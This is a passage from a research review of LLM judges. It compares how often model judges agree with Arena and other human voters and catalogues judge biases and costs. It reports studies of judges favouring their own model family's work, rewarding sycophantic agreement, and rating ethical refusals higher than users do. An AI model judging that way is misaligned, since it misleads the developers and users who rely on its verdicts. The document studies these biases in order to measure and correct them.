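Suppose the copy trained on the first group's votes sides with that group on 60% of the disputed pairs, while the copy trained on the second group's votes sides with the first group on 45%. The choice of voters would then have shifted the verdicts by 15 percentage points. If general ability or pretraining fully explained the verdicts, the two copies should behave alike. The third copy would show which group the model agreed with more often before it was trained on any votes.

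Using disputed pairs matters because, on pairs where the groups agree, a copy could match its own group just by recognising the better reply.

The groups should differ in taste rather than competence. If one group were dietitians and the other lay people, the copy trained on the dietitians' votes might agree with them because it had learned more about nutrition. A clearer test would use two equally knowledgeable groups, one that prefers short answers and one that prefers thorough ones.

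A copy could still side with its own group just because it favours familiar text, since preference training makes the kind of reply that group likes more probable. Rewording the test replies without changing their meaning would help to show whether this is happening. A preference for particular wording should then weaken, while a preference for a quality such as thoroughness should survive.

The test would need a lot of votes. MultiPref, the dataset Jha studied, has only about 265 pairs on which the experts unanimously chose one winner and the crowd workers unanimously chose the other. Even if researchers kept all of these pairs for testing, the margin of error on each copy's result would be about six percentage points, so they could easily miss a small effect. They would need either many more comparisons or two groups that disagree more often.

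## Do newer and stronger models agree with people more?

On open-ended chat, newer judges have not clearly improved on GPT-4, and in one recent comparison the larger models matched voters less often than cheaper ones. If Zheng and colleagues' claim about strong models holds in general, agreement should rise with ability. Agreement does rise when judges mark answers against a known correct one, but only up to a point.

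### Why the headline figures fell

In the 2023 Arena data, GPT-4 chose the same reply as the voter 87% of the time when both picked a winner. Later figures are closer to two-thirds. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on votes from Search Arena, where the chatbots search the web before answering. GPT-4.1 picked the user's winner in 2,298 battles and the other chatbot in 1,102, agreeing with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same rate, 67.7%, for GPT-4o on votes from the ordinary Arena.

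Part of the drop in agreement comes from scoring. In 2023, if GPT-4's verdict flipped when the two answers were swapped, it counted as a tie, which removed many comparisons on which GPT-4 was unsure. GPT-4.1 judged each pair only once, in a random order. It called a tie in only about 4% of battles, while users called a tie or rejected both answers in 32%.

The 2023 figures put a rough upper limit on the effect of the scoring rule. GPT-4 and the voter picked the same winner in 55% of comparisons and opposite winners in 8%, and in another 28% only one of them picked a winner. Suppose GPT-4 was always the undecided one, and that a forced choice would have matched the voter half the time. Its agreement would then have been (55 + 14) / (55 + 8 + 28), or about 76%. On these assumptions, the scoring rule accounts for at most 11 points of the 19-point fall.

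Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the comparisons, because the chatbots are now more evenly matched. Norman and colleagues found that newer models still do about as well as GPT-4 on the old MT-bench votes. Frick and colleagues chose 20 strong and popular chatbots for their test because they expected these to be harder to tell apart. On closely matched pairs in 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time, which is close to the newer figures. The effect of closer competition is hard to isolate, though, because the requests and voters also changed and neither study ran the original GPT-4 on its votes.

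### Small differences between judges

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to test both LLM judges and reward models. It contains 16,038 Arena comparisons voted on by 6,120 people. These are some of the results, with all the LLM judges using the same instructions:

| Judge | Matches the vote | Rank correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 0.97 |
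| GPT-4o mini | 66.5% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, later version | 65.7% | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, earlier version | 62.6% | 0.94 |
| A simple rule that prefers the longer reply | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Frick, Li and colleagues' blog post about the benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, labels these scores as covering only the harder requests, so the scores may not apply to all 16,038 comparisons.

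Newer and larger models agree with people somewhat more. The later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored three points higher than the earlier one, and GPT-4o beat its smaller version by one point, or by four with different instructions. But the whole range is narrow. GPT-4o scored only eight points higher than a rule based solely on length, and combining several judges raised the best score to just 68.6%.

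The Skywork reward model was barely better than guessing at predicting individual votes, yet it ranked chatbots about as accurately as GPT-4o did. Which measure matters depends on how the model is used. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick preferred replies to 8,000 requests, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's choices. Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the resulting chatbots. A reward model's accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of its chatbot's popularity, while the accuracy of its ranking, measured by rank correlation, had almost no predictive value. The copy trained on Skywork's choices did no better than the original Llama model. A high rank correlation is therefore a reason to trust a judge's leaderboard, but not to train a chatbot on its choices.

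### When cheaper judges are closer to voters

Han and Kim ran the most direct test of whether stronger current models agree with voters more. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results, then had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of replies from nine chatbots. The votes date from 2025, and the sample includes only battles where the voter picked a winner.

The non-tie agreement rates below are estimates from the published kappas and tie rates, assuming that the left and right replies win about equally often:

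| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Estimated non-tie agreement | Same verdict in both orders | Rank correlation with voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 88% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 89% | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 79% | 0.22 |

Opus and Sonnet are larger and more expensive than the other three. They agreed with voters less than Haiku did, even though they gave the same verdict in both orders more often, so inconsistency alone does not explain their lower agreement. Haiku and Opus differed by about six points over more than 3,000 battles, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

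The difference also affected conclusions about which chatbot was better. The votes showed a statistically clear winner for 23 pairs of chatbots, and Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the winner in 22 of them. Opus reached a clear result for only 17 pairs and matched the votes on 15. Sonnet matched the votes on 17 of its 19 clear results, and Luna on 7 of 14, which is no better than guessing.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about ability. Luna ran with reasoning off, and Opus and Sonnet ran at low effort, so the results may not reflect what these models can do. Haiku belongs to an earlier generation than the other two Claude models, so they differ in more than size. With nine chatbots, the gap in rank correlation amounts to only four more pairs in the wrong order. Part of the disagreement also involves Anthropic's own chatbots. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out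 of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth.

Noisy votes could also explain low agreement. Han and Kim cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena's own team in which twelve models judged 1,460 recent battles. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Noise limits the score of even a perfect judge, so it could explain why agreement has stopped rising, but not why Opus and Sonnet scored below Haiku on the same votes. That gap suggests that Opus and Sonnet apply a different standard.

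### Where ability does help

The best contrary evidence comes from a task with correct answers. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of 1,994 answers to factual and technical questions. The models marked how closely each answer matched a reference answer. Three trained people had marked the same answers as correct, partly correct or wrong.

A model had to pass two tests to reach the top tier. First, its marks had to correlate with the average human mark at 0.80 or higher. Second, its kappa with the human markers had to be no more than one standard deviation below their kappa with one another, which averaged 0.80. Thirty-six models passed the first test and 27 passed both. Four of those 27 agreed with people noticeably more than people agreed with one another.

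Agreement rose steeply with size among small models, then levelled off:

| Models | Chance-corrected agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | 0.01, 0.63, 0.73, 0.80, 0.79 |
| Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters | 0.56, 0.69, 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 0.53, 0.75, 0.79 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat, in order of release | 0.72, 0.73, 0.81, 0.79, 0.72 |

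A model needs a certain level of competence to do this task, but beyond that level, larger models did little better. Newer models were not reliably better either. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 reached the top tier, but GPT-5-chat did not, and its score was almost the same as GPT-4's.

These results are little evidence about taste, because a judge given the correct answer mainly has to recognise that two texts mean the same thing, and people agree closely about that. The top-ranked judge, Mixtral-8x22B, had also written some of the answers, which may have helped it. The study is still good evidence that current models can replace human markers when there is a reference answer, but that claim is much narrower than the one about chat.

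### Reports that people and judges value differently

Many newer tasks end in a long piece of work rather than a chat reply. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, ran a website where users upload their own data and compare two complete analyses by unnamed models. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The researchers then had three current models judge 500 of the comparisons:

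| Judge | Agreement with users | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The judges agree with people about as often as GPT-4o did in 2024, but their rankings match people's much less well. Close competition between the models doesn't explain this well, because many pairs were far from equal. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 78.6%. Users preferred the analysis that took longer to run in 69% of all votes, so always picking the slower analysis would have matched users' choices about as often as the judges did.

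Users and judges preferred different things. When one report had more figures, users chose it 70% of the time and the judges 57% of the time on average. The judges leaned more towards analyses that used more tools and produced more files, and their explanations put more weight on validation and statistical support. In a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event happens, the user chose the report with better charts, but all three judges chose the other one. Two of them praised it for properly handling cases where the event had not yet happened, and for not treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

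Sun and colleagues also looked at the 37 comparisons in which the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users chose it in about 41%. This suggests that the judges give more weight to correctness than users do, but the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, and an independent statistician might have disagreed. With only 37 comparisons, the users' percentage also has a margin of error of about 16 points.

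Such conflicts can explain only a small part of the overall disagreement. GPT-5.6 Luna and the users disagreed on 169 of the 500 comparisons. Luna chose the more correct report in 29 of the 37 cases and users did in 15, so they disagreed on at most 30 of these cases. For each of the three judges, these cases make up at most roughly a fifth of all disagreements with users.

### Stories with no correct answer

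Fiction has no correct answer that could show a judge is right when it disagrees with readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs. The researchers built a judge from two Llama models and a Qwen model to score each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and authenticity.

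| Reasoning model and its rival | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, choosing how long to reason, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, set to reason longer, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The contrast between 98% and 55% overstates the disagreement, because the first figure is a share of pairs and the second is a share of votes. If 60% of readers had preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always chose GPT-5 would have matched the majority every time. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence of disagreement, because readers leaned towards V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge and readers matched on overall preference only 30% of the time.

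There was also little shared opinion for a judge to match, since two readers picked the same story only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers think this reflects real differences in taste, because most readers were consistent about which qualities they valued and all seven agreed on a few clear cases. A judge that gives nearly the same answer for every pair doesn't capture those differences.

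In an earlier test, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings on an older collection of 97 stories, though the researchers consider that estimate optimistic because they had used the same ratings to choose the judge's components. The older stories varied much more in quality, so this is another case where a judge succeeded on items of very different quality but not on items of similar quality. One possible cause is style, since the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so sentence length cannot be the whole explanation.

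This study is weak evidence about the strongest judges, since two of the three models in its judge date from 2024. It does show that LLM judges can strongly prefer the output of a newer kind of model when readers do not.

### A worse stand-in or a better judge?

When a strong judge disagrees with voters, it may be worse at predicting their preferences, better at judging correctness, or both. If voters prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it, a judge that picks the correct answer fails to predict their votes but is more useful to someone who needs the right answer.

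The correctness reading has some support from tests where a program, rather than another LLM, decides what is right. Frick and colleagues gave judges pairs of replies from the same model, one correct and one incorrect. Comparing two judges on these pairs and on Arena votes shows where the stronger one gains:

| What the judge had to identify | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The reply the voter chose | 67% | 66% |
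| The correct answer to a multiple-choice question (MMLU-Pro) | 81% | 71% |
| The correct answer to a mathematics problem (MATH) | 86% | 81% |
| The correct answer to an advanced science question (GPQA) | 63% | 57% |
| The reply that followed instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58% | 56% |
| The working computer program (MBPP-Plus) | 54% | 54% |

Claude was clearly better than the other judge at recognising correct answers to knowledge and mathematics questions, but hardly better at predicting votes. So a judge can improve in ways that agreement with voters does not measure. The results also depend partly on the wording of the prompt. With different judging instructions, Claude's mathematics score fell from 86% to 63%, a larger change than the gap between the two models. Neither judge was much better than guessing at identifying working code, so a strong model's confident verdict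 can still be wrong.

Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not check which replies were correct. Their results therefore show only that these models are worse stand-ins for Arena voters. The data-science results better support the idea that stronger models give more weight to correctness, but the judges set the standard for correctness themselves. For the stories, there is evidence only that the models are worse stand-ins for people.

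The judges in DSArena chose correctness over presentation more often than users did, which suggests that their verdicts come from competence rather than from preferences absorbed through RLHF. But current models have also been trained extensively on tasks with checkable answers, which could have taught them to favour correctness over what voters like. GPT-4 may have relied more on human preferences in 2023 than its successors do now. The fact that agreement hasn't risen with newer or larger models is also only weak evidence against the RLHF hypothesis, because these models haven't necessarily learned from more human feedback, or from people like those who vote in the Arena.

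For a developer who wants to predict how a chatbot will rank with Arena visitors, a cheap model that has matched their recent votes is a better judge than a stronger one that hasn't. To find out whether the chatbot's answers are right, the developer needs a set of answers that experts or a program have already checked, rather than a judge that agrees with those visitors.

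## Which systematic errors do LLM judges make, and do people share them?

The order, length and formatting of two replies can bias an LLM judge, and judges can also overrate refusals, wrong answers and possibly their own writing. People share some of these errors. If a model learned an error from human raters, that would support the RLHF hypothesis by showing that feedback affects judging. Errors that people don't make must come from another part of post-training or from the way language models process text.

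Ye, Wang and colleagues tested LLM judges for twelve systematic errors in *Justice or Prejudice* (2024). They changed one thing about a comparison, for example by adding an invented book citation to the weaker reply, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. This method shows what affects a judge, but human votes are needed to tell whether the same things affect people. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore defines a bias as a gap between the judge's confidence and people's choices. If a judge gives longer replies a 75% chance of winning on average, and people choose them 65% of the time, its bias towards length is ten percentage points, rather than the 25 points by which its confidence exceeds an even chance. This definition suits a judge meant to predict people's votes, but not one meant to assess correctness.

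### The order of the replies

To test for order bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-bench question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

Claude-v1's inconsistency came partly from a bias towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by using answers so similar that people could not always tell which was better.

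Newer judges still change their verdicts when the order of the options is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries, and swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of their choices. The average was 31% for eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies that contain advertising. Norman and colleagues found lower rates, with a median of 9% on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons where one reply is objectively correct. The task explains at least some of this variation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges chose which of two texts was easier to read, and order mattered mostly when the texts were close in difficulty.

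The direction of the bias varies too. All three judges favoured the first answer in 2023, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second of two summaries. In the 908 comparisons where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. On MT-bench, though, Norman and colleagues found that Haiku's choices were only four points from an even split between the two positions.

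Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal this error. When Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison in the same order, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, but its choices were 19 points away from an even split.

There is less evidence about people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters chose the second reply about five percentage points more often than the first. The gap between positions for GPT-4 in the 2023 test was 25 points, but the answers in that test were nearly identical. The human gap may also partly reflect quality, because stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Showing people the same pair in both orders would be a better test, but *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation, avoided this because raters might remember their earlier choice.

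Judges probably did not learn order bias from human raters through standard RLHF. The reward model scores each reply separately, without information about which one the rater read first. If the order was random, a rater's habit of choosing the second reply would only add noise to the training data. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias comes from the training data or from the models' left-to-right processing of text. Reading direction alone can't explain it, since different models favour different positions.

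The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a tie. This doubles the cost and can throw away correct verdicts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a benchmark where one reply in each pair is clearly better. A cheaper method is to show each pair once in random order. The bias then largely cancels out over many comparisons, although individual verdicts remain unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also added three examples of good judgments to GPT-4's prompt, which raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each verdict four times as expensive. They warned that more consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

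### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favor padded replies. They took 23 replies that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and inserted the reworded items before the originals. This doubled the length of each list without adding information. GPT-4 preferred the padded reply in two cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%).

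Norman and colleagues argue that newer judges have largely overcome this problem. For all 21 of their models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 on MT-bench. That is surprisingly low, because longer replies win more often than not in the Arena, so a judge that agreed with people would probably show some correlation even if it had no bias. The researchers used only one judging prompt and caution against assuming the result holds for others.

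People's own liking for length depends on who they are. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' votes with LLM verdicts on almost 50,000 pairs of Arena replies. The analysis estimated how much a reply's chance of winning rose when its length increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how much replies typically vary:

| Who judged | Increase in the chance of winning |
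|---|---|
| Arena users | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.5 points |

GPT-4o favored longer replies less strongly than users did. The analysis controlled for refusals and for how closely a reply resembled the request, but not for quality, so some of the effect of length may come from longer replies being more useful.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated length from content by measuring how much of each answer had no counterpart in the answer it was paired with. They studied 12,249 votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. These voters favoured answers with more distinct content, but length itself had no significant effect on their votes. Two LLM judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B, strongly preferred longer answers to the same questions.

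Judges could plausibly have learned to favor longer replies from people such as Arena voters, because a reward model can detect length in a single reply. But Hou and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on one of their four judges, Skywork-Critic-70B, which was also the only one trained specifically as a reward model. Neither study included a base model, so it is unclear whether the preference for length comes from human feedback.

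Telling a judge to ignore length has little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Length-controlled scoring instead corrects the results afterwards, using a statistical model such as:

log-odds that A wins = A's advantage at equal length + γ × (length of A − length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. An analyst estimates γ, the effect of length, from many comparisons, then calculates A's win rate with the length difference set to zero. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons, for log-odds of about 0.41, and its longer replies account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 gives a win rate of about 53%. A version of AlpacaEval uses this kind of correction.

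The method can overcorrect. If replies are longer because they contain more useful information, it removes some of the credit they deserve. If the aim is to predict Arena votes, it should remove only the part of the judge's preference for longer replies that voters don't share.

### Style and formatting

Tone can affect a judge much more than a factual error. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues altered every answer from one chatbot and measured how far its score fell on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

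| Change to the answers | Fall in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The judge's instructions listed correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, without ranking them by importance. Even so, the judge could apparently penalize a chatbot more for being brief than for being wrong. But shortening an answer may remove useful detail, so part of that penalty could be deserved.

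Feuer and colleagues did not ask people to judge the altered answers. People might also strongly dislike the sarcastic replies, and many would miss a single wrong fact. The researchers compared rankings of eight leading models from Arena votes and from Arena-Hard's LLM judge with their rankings on two benchmarks that have known answers, LiveBench and HELM. The Arena vote ranking had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, while the judge's ranking had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40. This suggests that voters' preferences are closer to measured ability than the judge's are, but eight models are too few to be confident.

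*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* compared LLM judges with people on formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o preferred formatted text 53% of the time, within three percentage points of the human rate, while the other four judges had a strong formatting bias. Language models can therefore avoid this bias, and differences in training may explain why only some have it. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, lowering the bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for a Gemini model and from 0.68 to 0.49 for a Claude model.

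### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. A common explanation is that human raters reward agreement and RLHF passes this preference on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three sets of human votes. A language model rated how strongly each reply supported or challenged the user's claims:

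| Source of votes | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena: website visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment: raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was therefore weak, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in the Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A model trained on Arena votes could therefore learn some sycophancy from people, while one trained on Community Alignment probably would not.

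LLM judges can also introduce sycophancy through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into marking criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played down the same values. The team chose these values because they were likely to reward agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. So a judge can reward sycophancy because of how it interprets a value, even if no human rater preferred the sycophantic reply.

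The researchers recommend checking preference data for cases where the user is wrong and giving those cases enough weight in training. Finding out whether LLM judges are more sycophantic than people would require comparing the judges' verdicts with people's votes on the same pairs of replies.

### Self-preference

In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the higher win rates were due to self-preference, because the data were limited and the judges also favoured some other models.

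The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a strong model may choose its own reply because that reply is better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate bias from quality by taking the win rate a judge gave its own replies and subtracting the win rate three other language models gave them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own replies to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, but the other models preferred them in 54.5%, so Qwen showed no self-preference on this measure.

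The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference score of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for its post-trained version. This is evidence against the idea that post-training creates self-preference. Larger models also had lower scores.

However, a model can also score high on this measure because it is a poor judge. Suppose a small model's replies deserve to win 10% of the time. If the model guesses when judging them, it will choose its own replies 50% of the time and score 40 points without favoring itself. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 points when judging its own replies against those of the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. The base Llama's high score could have the same cause, as small base models are often poor judges.

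Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by first testing each judge's competence. They kept only judges that picked the better reply in at least 80% of easy comparisons. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave replies from 20 models scores out of ten, and the team treated two replies as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. A judge showed self-preference if it chose its own reply from these equal pairs more often than a baseline predicted.

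With this method, more capable models often had a stronger self-preference, the opposite of what Chen, Wang and colleagues found. The competence test may explain the difference, because it removes judges that guess. But the method may have treated some unequal replies as equal, because the two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the replies.

Another approach is to have two models judge the same work. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared its own programming work with the other's. They picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each chose its own family's work, and in 5% each chose the other's. Differences in quality can't explain this imbalance, because both judges saw the same work. About half of the effect came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective criterion.

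Judges may also favour text written by models over text written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments where models chose between the two. It found this preference, but no detectable extra preference for the judge's own text.

Human voters can't have self-preference in this sense, since they didn't write the replies, but they could favor the same style as LLM judges. Style does seem to matter. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the replies in one style, the base Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting may also have evened out the replies' quality, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare replies on one quality at a time. Using a judge from a different model family avoids the most direct form of the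 problem, but would not remove a general preference for model-written text.

### Refusals

Judges are more favourable than users towards chatbots that refuse a request on ethical grounds. Pasch separated these refusals from technical ones, where a chatbot says it lacks an ability or information, such as access to current news. With ties excluded, the published results give these win rates:

| Type of reply | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
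|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

With ties counted, ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons judged by users, 31% of those judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama. The two models treated technical refusals much as users did, so general leniency towards unhelpful replies doesn't explain the difference.

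Pasch attributes the gap to training that rewards models for following safety rules. ChatGPT's low ratings for violent stories could have a similar cause. If so, post-training has made the judges worse at predicting users' votes. RLHF could have caused this, because developers may instruct paid raters to prefer safe replies. The judges would then have learned human preferences, but not those of Arena users. Pasch did not test a judge without safety training, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

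The voters in this comparison had made the refused requests themselves, and someone else might have approved of the refusals. In another study of Arena votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch found that users disliked refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

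Users' behaviour outside the Arena's voting system also suggests that they dislike refusals, at least from some chatbots. To estimate the effect of a refusal, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that a chatbot may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

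A developer who wants to predict users' votes could compare the judge's verdicts with those votes on refusals alone, then correct for the difference. But the correction would also reward chatbots for answering requests they should refuse, so it makes sense only if the goal is to predict votes.

### Wrong answers

GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that it was able to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten problems, in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect answer correct:

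| Instructions to GPT-4 | Failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Standard judging prompt | 14 |
| Solve the problem step by step, then judge | 6 |
| Judge using a solution GPT-4 had produced separately | 3 |

The researchers concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled GPT-4. The separate solution helped because GPT-4 had produced it without seeing those answers. With only ten problems, the difference between 6 and 3 failures could be due to chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is large.

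The newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested, which hardly improved on GPT-4 at matching the old MT-bench votes, differ much more in how well they recognise correct answers:

| Judge | Matches people's votes (MT-bench) | Chooses the correct reply (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

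GPT-5.4 and Gemini did this with their built-in reasoning switched off, so they might do even better with it on.

LMSYS's check of Arena votes suggested that people make this error too. But models needn't have learned it from people, because any judge that doesn't check an answer carefully can accept a wrong one. The large gains on JudgeBench, with almost none on MT-bench, suggest that this error depends mainly on the judge's competence.

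A reference solution helps only if it is right. A judge that writes its own solution and gets it wrong may reject a correct reply, so a solution checked by a person or a program is safer. Reference solutions don't work for open-ended requests, although a judge could still check the facts in a reply.

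## How much human labour does an LLM judge save?

An LLM judge costs far less than people do for the same comparisons, so developers can afford to test every new version of a chatbot. But they still need human votes to estimate accurately how often people would prefer that chatbot. When researchers have combined LLM verdicts with human votes to make this estimate, the verdicts have usually replaced less than half of the votes, and sometimes only about an eighth.

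### What a comparison costs

Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers a median of $21 an hour in 2023. Having them compare one chatbot with a reference model on 805 instructions cost $242, or about 30 cents per comparison. The MT-bench votes cost roughly 39 cents each, at $20 per rater.

Liu and colleagues estimated in 2025 what developers pay for access to commercial models when they test one more chatbot. The table adds the human figure for comparison:

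| Test | Instructions or items | Who judges the replies | Cost per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 805 | Crowd workers | $242 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | LLM judge | $20 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | LLM judge | $10 |
| Arena-Hard's instructions with a shorter judging prompt | 500 | GPT-4o | $2 |
| MixEval | 1,000 | A program or an LLM, using known answers | $0.10 |
| AlignEval | 2,671 | Nobody, because the chatbot itself acts as the judge | $0 |

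Human judges therefore cost about 24 times as much as AlpacaEval for the same number of instructions. At $21 an hour, $242 pays for 11 to 12 hours of work. A company can easily afford that once, but not for every small change to a model.

Specialists charge more than crowd workers, so replacing them would save more money per vote. But the dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with GPT-4 less often than members of the public did. The savings per vote are therefore largest in fields where an LLM judge is a less reliable substitute.

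Automatic benchmarks also need rechecking against people's judgements. Liu and colleagues found that all the automatic benchmarks they examined matched the Arena's ranking less closely than their creators had reported. Detecting this required a continuing supply of human votes. The match was probably weaker because the newer chatbots were stronger and harder to rank.

### Pairs or single scores

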